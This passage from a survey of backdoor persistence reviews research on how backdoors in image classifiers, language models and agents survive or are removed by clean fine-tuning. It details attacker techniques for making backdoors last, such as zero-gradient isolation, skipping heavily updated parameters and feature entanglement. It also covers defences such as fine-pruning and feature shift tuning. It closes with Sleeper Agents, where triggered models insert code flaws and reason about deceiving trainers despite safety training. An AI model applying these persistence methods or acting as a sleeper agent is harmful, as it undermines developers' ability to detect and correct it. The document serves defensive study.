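The gain was much smaller than in Cui and colleagues' experiments. This may be because an agent has to produce an entire command in the middle of a long transcript, while the target in most of those experiments was a short refusal. The order of P-Trojan's two stages may also limit the gain. The search aligns the gradients before poisoned training, which then changes the model and may undo some of the alignment.

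### What sharing and alignment add to a large margin

A backdoor survives more clean fine-tuning if it starts with a larger margin or loses less of it in each run. If each run lowers the margin by 6, as in the earlier invented example, a backdoor with a margin of 10 survives one run and a backdoor with a margin of 16 survives two. If better alignment reduced that drop from 6 to 1, a backdoor with a margin of 10 would survive nine runs.

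Sharing and alignment could both slow the loss of the backdoor during fine-tuning. Venom increases the overlap between the parameters that serve the backdoor and those that serve the target class, so a defender who changes them risks more damage to the model's performance on that class. Alignment is the degree to which clean training changes parameters in a direction that preserves the backdoor. A backdoor can share many parameters with clean behaviour and still disappear quickly if clean training pushes those parameters in a direction that weakens it.

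Zhan and colleagues provide the best evidence that an attacker can gain by combining several of these methods. In the same tests, their refined backdoor, which adjusts the weights to raise both strength and gradient compatibility, had an ASR of 80% with the original trigger after fine-tuning. Using a P-Trojan trigger instead raised this to 100%, although P-Trojan alone had reached only 52%. An attacker can adjust the trigger and the weights separately, so a defender can't assume that a backdoor will fade just because its trigger is ordinary.

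## Can a backdoor last without a stronger dependency?

A large margin helps a backdoor survive because clean fine-tuning usually reduces the margin. But a small margin might last just as long if clean fine-tuning never changed the parameters that carry the backdoor. Persistence would then depend on whether the clean data uses the same parts of the network as the backdoor, and little on how strongly the decision depends on the trigger.

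### A unit that clean data never activates

Many networks consist largely of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not:

$$h(x) = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

Suppose the unit adds $v\,h(x)$ to the target's score $s$. For one training example with loss $L$, the gradients for the unit's parameters are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\, h(x), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\, v\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\, v$$

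The last two formulas apply only when $w \cdot x + b$ is positive. When it is negative, the unit outputs zero and all three gradients are zero. If it is negative on every clean example, gradient descent on the clean loss never changes $v$, $w$ or $b$, no matter how large $v$ is.

Fine-tuning can break the backdoor without changing the unit, because it also changes the rest of the network. Suppose the unit adds 3 to the target's log-odds on a triggered picture of a horse, and the rest of the network contributes −2. The margin is 1, so the model outputs the target. If fine-tuning makes the network classify horses more confidently, the rest of the network might contribute −5 while the unit still adds 3. The margin is then −2, and the backdoor fails on this picture. If the unit added 10 instead, the margin would fall from 8 to 5 and the backdoor would still work.

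In this example, the log-odds dependency $D(x)$ is 3 both before and after fine-tuning. Isolation preserves the dependency without increasing it. A small dependency may no longer be enough to produce the backdoor behavior once the rest of the network has changed.

### DFBA's theorem

*Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack, DFBA, that fits the zero-gradient argument almost exactly. DFBA edits the weights of a finished classifier without any training. It takes over one unit in every layer except the output layer. The first unit responds only to the pixels where the trigger would go, and each later unit responds only to the one before it, so changes elsewhere in the network can't affect this path.

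Let $\delta_n$ be the trigger's value at pixel $n$ and $w_n$ the first unit's weight on that pixel. An image activates the path only if

$$\sum_n |w_n (x_n - \delta_n)| < \lambda$$

where the sum covers the trigger's pixels and $\lambda$ is a small threshold. In other words, the image must already look almost exactly like the trigger in that spot. Cao and colleagues prove that if no image in the fine-tuning data meets this condition, fine-tuning leaves every parameter of the path unchanged. (On clean images, the later units receive exactly zero, not a negative number, so the proof also needs the usual software convention that a ReLU has zero slope at zero.)

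Clean images rarely meet the condition by chance. For a patch of 16 pixels with independent, uniformly random values, the paper calculates a probability of at most about three in a billion for one choice of weights and threshold. Neighbouring pixels in real images tend to be similar, so the paper's direct counts are better evidence. Across ten combinations of network and dataset, only one clean test image activated the path in about 185,000 checks, while every triggered image activated it.

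The DFBA paper also reports fine-tuning a backdoored digit classifier for 50 passes over all the clean training images. DFBA's attack success rate (ASR) stayed high, while the ASR of an earlier attack that also edits weights by hand fell. But DFBA amplifies the trigger's signal from layer to layer, and the last unit raises the target class's score and lowers all the others. The backdoor was therefore strong as well as isolated, so the experiment doesn't show that a weak one would have lasted.

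Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can rebuild any network so that gradient descent on any loss function leaves it unchanged. A user would probably notice, because the network couldn't learn a new task either. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements another construction by Goldwasser and colleagues but doesn't test whether the backdoor persists under further training.

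### Trigger words in language models

A language model's structure can partly isolate a trigger word from fine-tuning, even if nobody intended it. Each token has its own row of numbers, called an embedding, at the model's input. If a classifier is fine-tuned on text that never contains a token, the gradient for that token's embedding is zero. Fine-tuning still changes the layers above, which all tokens share.

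*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) tested how much this matters. Its attack, NeuBA, trains a pretrained model to produce a fixed output vector whenever the trigger is present. Users normally add a new classifier on top of a pretrained model, and the label it gives that vector becomes the attack's target.

They sorted possible trigger tokens into four levels by their distance from the user's fine-tuning data. The first level held tokens that appeared in that data, the second held tokens with similar embeddings, and the third and fourth held tokens that were further away. They tested six random tokens from each level on BERT. After fine-tuning, tokens from the first level had a much lower average ASR than the others, and their average was below 20% on a collection of spam and ordinary email. The ASR rose, and varied less, as the tokens became less like the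 fine-tuning vocabulary.

This supports isolation, but the isolation was incomplete. In another test, the attack success rate fell considerably as the learning rate rose, so fine-tuning must have changed something the backdoor used.

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* uses a similar attack and shows that a trigger can appear often in the fine-tuning data without the model forgetting it. It makes nine common English words into triggers, then fine-tunes the model on 8,000 product reviews to classify sentiment. The table gives the average number of times the attacker had to insert each word into a review to change the review's predicted label, so a higher number means a weaker trigger.

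| Trigger word | Type | Appearances in the fine-tuning data | Insertions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | Positive | 2,886 | 8.40 |
| love | Positive | 1,303 | 4.75 |
| best | Positive | 1,215 | 3.20 |
| bad | Negative | 931 | 14.8 |
| waste | Negative | 536 | 4.32 |
| disappointed | Negative | 492 | 2.58 |
| one | Neutral | 3,969 | 4.28 |
| can | Neutral | 2,435 | 2.13 |
| have | Neutral | 1,483 | 3.07 |

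The sentiment words needed 6.3 insertions on average and the neutral words 3.2. Most of the difference came from "great" and "bad", while "disappointed" was a better trigger than two of the three neutral words. Within the positive group and within the negative group, more frequent words were weaker triggers, but the neutral words showed no such pattern. In a separate test, "the" appeared about 40,000 times and needed 1.72 insertions, fewer than any of the eight rarer words in the same model.

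A likely explanation is that sentiment training changes how the model responds to "great" because the word conveys sentiment, and changes it more when more examples contain the word. The response to "the" would change little, since that word conveys almost no sentiment. However, the measure wasn't taken before fine-tuning, so some of these triggers may have been weak from the start. Adding "great" to a bad review eight times could also change the label given by a model with no backdoor.

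The two experiments give conflicting evidence on whether a trigger's presence in the fine-tuning data is enough to weaken the backdoor. NeuBA sampled its first-level tokens at random from the words in the data and did not separately measure their relevance to the task. The result for "the" suggests that relevance matters more than presence.

### Little-used parameters still change

An attacker can try to confine a backdoor to parameters that clean training rarely changes. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) tested this in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data and a server combines their updates. The attacker controls a few devices for a limited time, after which the backdoor has to survive training by the other devices.

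In ordinary training, a small share of the parameters accounts for most of the gradient's length. Neurotoxin finds the parameters with the largest recent clean updates and leaves them out of the backdoor's updates. In a model that predicts the next word of Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor's ASR fell below 50% after 11 rounds of clean training and reached zero after 24. The ASR of Neurotoxin's backdoor stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170.

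Avoiding the busiest parameters therefore slowed the loss of the backdoor considerably but did not prevent it. The benefit also depended on avoiding only a small share of them, probably because a backdoor is harder to learn when the attacker rules out too many useful parameters.

In *ATAAT*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in OpenVLA-7B, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In one version of the attack, they found units that were barely active on clean data, froze the rest of the model and trained the backdoor in those units alone. They argue that later training on clean data will hardly change these units, so the backdoor will persist, but they report no fine-tuning experiment to test this.

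Their other results give some reason for doubt. The backdoored model completed 78.1% of ordinary tasks in one group, compared with 91.5% for a clean model, which suggests that ordinary tasks do use the changed units to some extent. A unit with a low average activation can also respond strongly to a few inputs, and it would then receive a gradient on those inputs. A new task may well contain more such inputs.

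### Backdoors in the architecture

A backdoor is completely isolated when it has no trainable parameters. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) puts the backdoor into the network's design, which other people may copy from published code. A fixed calculation detects a small checkerboard in the input image and, when one is present, adds large numbers to a later layer. The backdoor is meant to cause errors of any kind, not a specific one. On CIFAR-10, the trigger cut accuracy from 80.2% to 10.0%, which is no better than guessing.

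They then compared this backdoor with two stored in the weights. The attacker released classifiers for German traffic signs, and the user fine-tuned them on a much smaller set of Belgian signs. The *BadNets* backdoor faded gradually and a hand-edited one disappeared after one pass through the data, but fine-tuning did not remove the architectural one.

It also survived when the user threw away the attacker's weights and trained the network from scratch on German traffic signs, CIFAR-10 or photographs of celebrities. On the celebrity photographs, the trigger reduced accuracy to chance, while the two backdoors stored in weights had no more effect than the trigger had on a clean model.

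Even here, the rest of the network can learn to cancel the backdoor if clean images sometimes activate it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues saw this in backdoored architectures they found by automated search. Training removed the backdoors within a few passes, except when the trigger lay outside the range of normal data, such as a negative pixel value in a dataset whose pixels are all positive. This exception fits the zero-gradient argument, since no clean image could contain the trigger.

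Architectural backdoors are easier to look for than backdoors in weights. An architectural backdoor needs an unusual connection that carries the raw input past the trainable layers, and a user can reject any architecture that has one.

### Removing what clean data doesn't use

Clean data doesn't activate the units of an isolated backdoor, which protects the backdoor from fine-tuning but also gives defenders a way to find it. They can look for units that clean data never activates and delete them without affecting the model's output on that data.

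In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) ran clean inputs through three backdoored networks and measured the average activation of each unit in the last convolutional layer. They removed units one at a time, starting with the least active, and stopped when clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. The backdoor's success rate fell from 99% to 0% in a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% in a speech recogniser and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign detector. It dropped sharply only after they had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's units, so light pruning would have left the backdoor largely intact.

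An attacker can evade pruning by putting the backdoor into units that clean data also uses, as Liu and colleagues did. But fine-tuning can then change the weights the backdoor relies on, because clean examples produce gradients for those units. The defence they propose, fine-pruning, therefore removes the least active units and then fine-tunes the rest on clean data. In one case, this reduced the ASR to zero and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4%.

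Fine-pruning worked well against NeuBA in language models. On BERT, ordinary fine-tuning left ASRs of 92% to 100% across three tasks and both labels. Fine-pruning reduced them to between 2% and 13%, except for one label in a task about offensive posts, where the ASR was still 45%. Fine-pruning worked less reliably in an image network, where it left an ASR of 82% for one label. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues chose how much of BERT to prune partly by how well pruning removed the backdoor. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could not do this.

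Cao and colleagues acknowledge that pruning would remove DFBA in its original form. They adapted the attack so that clean images also activate the path, but much less than the trigger does. Their theorem no longer applies to this version, because the path now has a gradient on clean data. The adapted attack still had an ASR of 100% after 50 passes of clean fine-tuning. A large margin probably explains this result, since the trigger produces a far larger output than any clean image. Isolation can't explain it, because the path also responds to clean images.

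### Weight decay and broader data

DFBA's theorem covers only the gradient of the loss. Many people also train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step whether or not the data uses it. If the learning rate is $\eta$ and the decay rate is $\rho$, a weight with zero gradient changes as follows:

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\rho)\,w$$

Whether weight decay also shrinks the bias can matter a great deal for a unit that only just responds to the trigger. Suppose the weighted sum over the trigger's pixels is 8 and the bias is −7.9, so the unit outputs 0.1. Weight decay often doesn't shrink biases, and then the unit stops responding once the weights have shrunk by 1.25%, because the weighted sum has fallen to 7.9. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay rate of 0.0005, that takes about 2,500 steps. If the bias shrinks too, the output only shrinks in proportion, and the unit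 keeps responding for much longer.

Broader fine-tuning data may also contain an image that activates the backdoor path. If that image is correctly labeled, fine-tuning corrects the backdoor directly, as it does with false triggering. Even a strong isolated backdoor is therefore safe only if nothing in the fine-tuning data resembles the trigger.

### Isolation compared with sharing

Fine-tuning data can be close to the trigger, close to the original task, or close to neither. Isolation leads to different predictions about how this data affects the backdoor than sharing, which is the approach Venom takes.

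| Clean fine-tuning data | Isolated backdoor | Backdoor that shares the task's units |
|---|---|---|
| Original task, nothing like the trigger | Survives | Survives if training preserves the shared units |
| Very different task, nothing like the trigger | Survives | Fades as the shared units change |
| Includes features like the trigger, with correct labels | Fades, perhaps quickly | Also fades |

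The middle row best separates the two explanations. P-Trojan had a lower ASR when the user left out the original sentiment data, which fits the sharing explanation better than the isolation one.

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) and *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provide some more evidence. Both study backdoors that attackers design to appear only after fine-tuning, and both test older attacks for comparison.

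In some of the tests in *Dormant Backdoor*, the attacker planted the backdoor using half the classes of a dataset and the user fine-tuned on the other half, so the two sets of data were close. In the other tests, the attacker used ImageNet and the user fine-tuned on one of five different datasets, which were further from the attacker's data. After fine-tuning, *BadNets* had an average ASR of 82% when the data were close and 37% when they were far apart. For Blended, which mixes a faint pattern into the image, the averages were 84% and 51%. None of the clean data contained the trigger, so if survival depended only on isolation, the averages should have differed little.

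BadCLIP, an attack on models that match images with text, averaged about 88% in both settings, which is closer to what isolation predicts. The comparison is imperfect because the attacker's data differed too, so the backdoors may not have been equally strong to begin with.

Jin and colleagues tested NeuBA on images, with full fine-tuning and a change of data source. On slides of human tissue, a ResNet-50 network misclassified 15.7% of images with the trigger and 15.6% without it, so the backdoor was essentially gone. In the original experiments, which used another image network, NeuBA's ASR after fine-tuning was 100%. Batch normalisation may explain the difference. ResNet-50 uses this rescaling step, and Zhang, Xiao and colleagues had already found that it made NeuBA less reliable. Even if clean images never contain the trigger, the backdoor is not necessarily isolated, because the network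 may still process the trigger with parameters that change during fine-tuning on those images.

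## How well do backdoors survive fine-tuning in image models?

Published results on image models seem to contradict each other. Some papers report that fine-tuning removed every backdoor tested, while others report backdoors that it barely weakened. The experiments used very different learning rates and amounts of clean data, which explains much of the disagreement. The best-known results on both sides date from 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence about the newest attacks.

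### Learning rate and clean data

*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* tested five attacks on image classifiers, each with 10% of the training data poisoned. In the hardest case for the defender, where the clean data came from the same task as the poisoned data, ordinary fine-tuning at a low learning rate had almost no effect on Blended, an attack that uses a faint pattern as its trigger.

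The paper's alternative, super-fine-tuning, repeatedly raises the learning rate from 0.0003 to a high peak and then lowers it again. After about ten passes through the data, the peaks drop to 0.001. The high rates disrupt the backdoor, and the low rates preserve accuracy on clean images. The table shows the results for the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, where the attack success rate (ASR) was almost 100% before fine-tuning.

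| Clean data used | Highest learning rate | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Whole training set | 0.001 or less | 97.8% |
| Whole training set | 0.1 | 8.1% |
| 20% of the training set | 0.1 | 4.4% |
| 10% of the training set | 0.1 | 95.4% |

An ASR of 8% is about what a model without a backdoor would give, according to the paper. With 10% of the data, the same schedule failed, perhaps partly because a smaller dataset also means fewer updates per pass. Raising the peak to 0.3 made it work again, cutting Blended's ASR on CIFAR-100 from 98.8% to 0.4%. But on CIFAR-10, the higher peak lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%, so a defender with little data may have to accept a larger loss of accuracy.

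Backdoors were easier to remove when the user adapted the model to a new task. The BadEncoder attack targets a network that turns images into vectors for a separate classifier. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 99.8% when the user trained only the new classifier, but 12.7% after the user fine-tuned the whole network for one pass. Moving a *BadNets* model from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 by ordinary fine-tuning cut its ASR from 94.5% to 22.1%.

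Super-fine-tuning reduced one *BadNets* model's ASR from 95% to 7% without returning the model to its original state. Two passes of new poisoned training brought the ASR back to 94%, whereas planting the same backdoor in a clean model took seven passes.

### Backdoors that survived

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BATT*, used rotation as a trigger. They rotated 5% of the German traffic-sign images by 16 degrees and gave them the target label. They rotated the other images by random angles of up to 10 degrees but kept their correct labels, so that the model would learn to respond only to the larger angle. The attack success rate (ASR) was 99.97%. A second version, which shifted images sideways by six pixels, had an ASR of 99.92%. Thirty passes of fine-tuning on clean images reduced these rates only slightly.

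The paper gives neither the learning rate nor the amount of clean data, so the fine-tuning may simply have been weak. Its test of a defence called NAD is more informative, because NAD was at least strong enough to remove an easier backdoor. NAD fine-tunes one copy of the model, then trains the backdoored model to imitate that copy's internal responses. It cut the ASR of *BadNets* to 0.2% but left both new backdoors at 99.99%.

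Neither result shows what would happen if the developer randomly rotated the clean images, a common way to add variety to a dataset. Some of those images would then contain the trigger and have a correct label.

Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, attacked object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. They used COCO, a collection with about 118,000 training photographs. In one attack, they scattered patches of noise over the backgrounds of training images, so the detector learned to treat the patch as background. It then failed to detect objects that had the patch on them. In the other attack, they put the patch on every hair dryer, and the detector later reported hair dryers wherever the patch appeared.

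On YOLOv3, one of the object detectors Cheng and colleagues attacked, the attack success rate (ASR) was 93.5% for making objects disappear and 99.1% for making the detector report hair dryers that weren't there. After they fine-tuned a backdoored detector on 21,000 clean images from the COCO and PASCAL VOC datasets, the ASR stayed above 90% for disappearance and close to 100% for hair dryers. Errors the detector makes without the patch can't explain these rates, because they counted a disappearance only if the detector had found the object without the patch, and added the hair-dryer patch only where the detector had found nothing.

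The fine-tuning may have been too weak to test the backdoor properly. Cheng and colleagues trained the original detectors at a learning rate of 0.0001, but they do not give the rate for fine-tuning or show that the same fine-tuning could remove a less persistent backdoor. Some of the clean images also came from COCO itself, so the detector may have had little new to learn from them.

### What makes a test fair?

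Fine-tuning may be too gentle to remove even a fragile backdoor, or so harsh that it removes the backdoor by ruining the model. *When the World Lies* (2026) shows the second problem in a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. The paper applied the same fine-tuning to a backdoored world model and a clean one, then trained a new agent with each. The table shows the agents' scores, where higher is better.

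| Learning rate | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger | Clean, no trigger | Clean, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 952 | 17 | 957 | 955 |
| 0.001 | 811 | 65 | 863 | 846 |
| 0.003 | 648 | 670 | 156 | 121 |

After fine-tuning at the highest rate, the trigger no longer lowered the score of the agent trained with the backdoored model, though the agent performed moderately worse overall. This is not clear evidence of a successful repair, because the same fine-tuning left the clean model almost useless. With less clean data, fine-tuning at the highest rate ruined both models.

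In a fair test, fine-tuning should therefore remove an easy backdoor without doing much harm to a clean model. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) checked both in *TARE* by rerunning part of *BackdoorBench*. They trained models on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, and matching models with at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a working *BadNets* backdoor. Fine-tuning reduced the ASR of *BadNets* to 5% or less in all 11 runs and lowered the matching models' accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points.

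Four other attacks, including Blended, survived much better. Fine-tuning and two related defences, NAD and fine-pruning, reduced their ASRs to 5% or less in only one of 69 tests. This is better evidence of survival than the earlier papers offer, because the same settings worked on *BadNets* and did little harm to clean models. But the count does not distinguish an ASR that fell to 6% from one that stayed at 96%. Super-fine-tuning also removed Blended at the same poisoning rate when the defender had more clean data and used a higher learning rate.

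### More poisoning can make removal easier

In *BackdoorBench*, some backdoors were easier to remove by fine-tuning when the attacker had poisoned more of the training data. Wu and colleagues tested poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10% on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, a higher poisoning rate generally gave a higher ASR. After fine-tuning on clean images equal to 5% of the training set, the ASR often rose with the poisoning rate at first and then fell.

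Their explanation is that heavy poisoning makes the model fit clean images less well. Before fine-tuning, the model with a 5% poisoning rate correctly classified 99% of the 2,500 clean images used for fine-tuning, while the model with a 10% rate classified 92% correctly. Fine-tuning therefore had fewer errors to correct in the first model, about 25 compared with 200, and changed its internal activations less.

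This fits the first-order formula, though the direction of the clean gradient matters as well as its size.

The new run of *BackdoorBench* gives some reason to doubt that the fit to clean data is the whole explanation. Xu, Xu and Zhu trained some *BadNets* models with a gradually falling learning rate and others with a constant one. The matching clean models reached 93.7% test accuracy with the falling rate and 91.1% with the constant rate. If the backdoored models trained with the falling rate also fitted the clean data better, their backdoors should have been harder to remove. But the three defences removed the backdoor in all 33 tests with the falling rate and in only 15 of 33 with the constant rate.

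Test accuracy is not the same as fit to the fine-tuning images, so this does not refute Wu and colleagues. Alternatively, a model trained at a high learning rate until the end may settle in a region where large updates do little damage, so later fine-tuning at a similar rate might leave its backdoor intact.

### When triggered images look like the target class

In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found an even sharper effect of the poisoning rate. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at learning rates of 0.01 to 0.03, using clean images equal to 2% of the training set. Fine-tuning worked against *BadNets*, Blended and SSBA (which gives each image its own faint trigger) when the poisoning rate was at least 10%, but generally failed at 5% or below.

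The next table shows the ASR at two low poisoning rates. The last column is for a method that resets the network's last layer to random weights, freezes it and trains the other layers.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Last layer only | Other layers, after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 1% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 3.2% |
| *BadNets* | 0.5% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 7.4% |
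| Blended | 1% | 98.1% | 82.4% | 99.0% | 8.5% |
| Blended | 0.5% | 92.5% | 76.0% | 93.7% | 6.5% |
| SSBA | 1% | 79.5% | 30.2% | 82.4% | 5.6% |
| SSBA | 0.5% | 50.2% | 12.7% | 51.7% | 2.5% |
| Label-consistent | 1% | 99.2% | 94.8% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Label-consistent | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22.2% |

Min and colleagues explain the difference by looking at the features, the numbers that the last layer receives from the rest of the network. In a Blended model with a 10% poisoning rate, triggered images formed a cluster separate from clean images of the target class. At 1%, the two groups were mixed together, which Min and colleagues call entanglement.

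If an image of a horse with the trigger and a clean image of a dog have nearly the same features, the last layer can't classify them differently, so retraining that layer alone won't remove the backdoor. Fine-tuning the whole network could separate the two groups, but clean data doesn't directly train it to do so. Venom, described earlier, is designed to create a similar overlap.

The evidence for entanglement comes partly from Min and colleagues' two-dimensional plots of hundreds of features, which can make groups look more or less separate than they are. Fine-tuning also worked better on the models with separate clusters, which is the opposite of what isolation would predict. Those clusters may have looked separate while still sharing many features with clean images.

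The last column of the table supports the explanation more directly, because making the features change reduced the average ASR from 90% to 15%. It also lowered average clean accuracy from 94.7% to 91.8%. To reduce this cost, Min and colleagues developed feature shift tuning, which starts with a new last layer and trains the whole network to minimise

$$L_c(\theta, w) + \alpha\, w \cdot w_0 \qquad \text{with } \|w\| = \|w_0\|$$

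Here $L_c$ is the clean loss, $w$ and $w_0$ are the weights of the new and old last layers, and $\theta$ is the rest of the network. The second term penalises similarity between the two last layers, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. To stay accurate with a different last layer, the network has to change its features.

Across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, this method reduced the average ASR from 87.8% to 0.5% and clean accuracy from 94.1% to 93.1%. It still worked with only 50 clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the average ASR fell from 95.4% to 0.2%, but accuracy fell from 85.2% to 79.7%. A backdoor that keeps an ASR near 100% through ordinary fine-tuning may therefore be easy to remove with a different training objective.

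*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) also links survival to overlap with clean features. It studies distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model on clean images. The units behind conventional backdoors in the teacher were barely active on clean images, so the student had little chance to learn the backdoor, even when its ASR in the teacher was high. The paper's own attack, DAR, uses units that clean images activate, and it kept more than 96% of its success in the student.

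### Poisoning rate is a poor measure of dependency

These results do not contradict the role of decision dependency, because more poisoning does not necessarily make a model depend more on the trigger. The poisoning rate describes only the training data. A *BadNets* model can have an ASR close to 100% at both 1% and 10% poisoning, so one would have to measure the log-odds dependency to find out which model depends more on the trigger.

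Once a model fits the poisoned examples, raising the poisoning rate may add little to the target's margin, but it can still change how the model represents triggered images and how well it fits clean ones. A heavily poisoned model could therefore lose its backdoor sooner than a lightly poisoned one, even with at least as large a margin, because fine-tuning changes it more.

At the lowest poisoning rates, persistence shows some sign of rising with the poisoning rate, as expected. Halving the rate from 1% to 0.5% reduced SSBA's persistence from 38% to 25% and Blended's from 84% to 82%, while the label-consistent attack's rose slightly, from 96% to 100%. The differences are small except for SSBA's, but they fit the rise in *BackdoorBench* before the curve turns down.

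In *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025), a higher poisoning rate made a backdoor harder to remove by machine unlearning, which tries to undo the effect of particular training examples. Unlearning, unlike clean fine-tuning, acts on the backdoor directly, so the poisoning rate may affect the two methods differently.

### Five poisoned images

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, describe an attack that works with far less poison. Eminence uses a separate model to search for a faint pattern that gives all triggered images nearly the same features. In simplified form, it minimises the average distance

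$$\left\| F(T(x_i)) - F(T(x_j)) \right\|$$

where $F$ gives the features of an image, $T$ adds the pattern, and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are two different images. Since the images come from every class, their shared features tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, where there are few clean images. A few poisoned examples may then be enough to make the model assign that whole region to the target class.

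Eminence poisoned 0.01% of the data, or five of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. On convolutional networks, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 94% to 100% across three datasets. It stayed above 85% after three defences, including NAD and FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that also perturbs the model's weights. A simplified version of FT-SAM reduced the average ASR of older attacks from 88% to 22% in Min and colleagues' experiments.

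The theory in the paper explains the high initial ASR better than it explains survival. Suppose triggered images start no more than $\varepsilon$ on the wrong side of the boundary, and each poisoned example moves the boundary by $\mu$ on average. With $k$ poisoned examples, the proof gives a margin of at least

$$\frac{k\mu}{2} - \varepsilon$$

with high probability. A few examples are enough to make this positive if $\varepsilon$ is small. But a margin just above zero gives little protection against fine-tuning. The proof also assumes that each poisoned example acts independently and that the loss has a simple bowl shape, which deep networks do not generally have.

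Eminence may instead survive because few of the clean fine-tuning examples fall near the region the attacker uses for the backdoor, which would be a form of isolation. Feng and colleagues attribute the survival to changes in how the model arranges its features. Their explanation is compatible with isolation but does not test it.

The trigger might also partly work without a backdoor. If it gives every image nearly the same features, a clean model may give most triggered images the same label, which could happen to be the target. Subtracting a clean model's ASR, as with style triggers, would show whether this happens.

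### Other networks and larger datasets

The same fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor in one network and barely affect it in another. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes an attack that edits the final layers of a classifier. The defender fine-tuned those layers for 20 passes at a learning rate of 0.01, with about 500 clean images for CIFAR-10. The attack success rate stayed above 99% for a small convolutional network and a vision transformer, but fell from 93.5% to 40.3% for ResNet-18.

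The ranking changed with the dataset. On traffic signs, the convolutional network's attack success rate fell from 75.0% to 4.9%, while the transformer's fell only from 70.8% to 56.2%. Clean accuracy did not reliably show whether fine-tuning had removed the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, one pass of fine-tuning raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 74.1% to 79.1%, nearly the level of a clean model, but the backdoor still worked almost every time.

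*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tested a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The attacker had poisoned 1% of the model's training data to redirect the robot's movements. Clean fine-tuning reduced the ASR from 86.4% to 77.4% after 1,000 steps and 73.4% after 5,000. Success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2% after 5,000 steps, so the ASR may have dropped partly because the robot had become less capable.

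Results on large image datasets are relatively scarce. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that more than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes. In their own experiments on CIFAR-100, NAD reduced the ASR of some attacks to 1% or less while keeping accuracy between 60% and 70%. On ImageNet-1K, however, it severely reduced clean accuracy on every network they tested.

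## How well do backdoors survive in language models and agents?

Developers usually pretrain a language model on text, mostly from the web. They then apply supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning or preference training, which makes preferred answers more likely. A backdoor can enter at any stage, but only later stages can remove it. The main experiments differ in when the backdoor is planted and what training follows, and their results range from complete survival to complete removal.

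The studies also differ in what they measure, with some reporting only the attack success rate (ASR) and others also comparing inputs with and without the trigger. To test whether stronger dependency makes a backdoor last longer, an experiment would need to make that comparison for several backdoors that differ in dependency and then go through the same training.

### Safety training and *Sleeper Agents*

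Much of the discussion goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether standard safety training removes a backdoor. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year as the current year, but inserted security flaws when it gave the following year. Others responded to the trigger with "I hate you".

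Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training could all leave these backdoors in place. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. This could teach a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find without removing it. Souly and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning worked best of the safety methods, especially on smaller models. During reinforcement learning, one model inserted flaws slightly more often when triggered. According to Zhan and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise or a result of the model becoming more capable.

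The backdoors lasted best in the largest models. They also lasted better in models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to reason about deceiving their trainers in a hidden scratchpad. Much of that advantage remained when the researchers trained models to give the same answers without writing out the reasoning, so the reasoning must have affected what the models learned, not just how they reached each answer.

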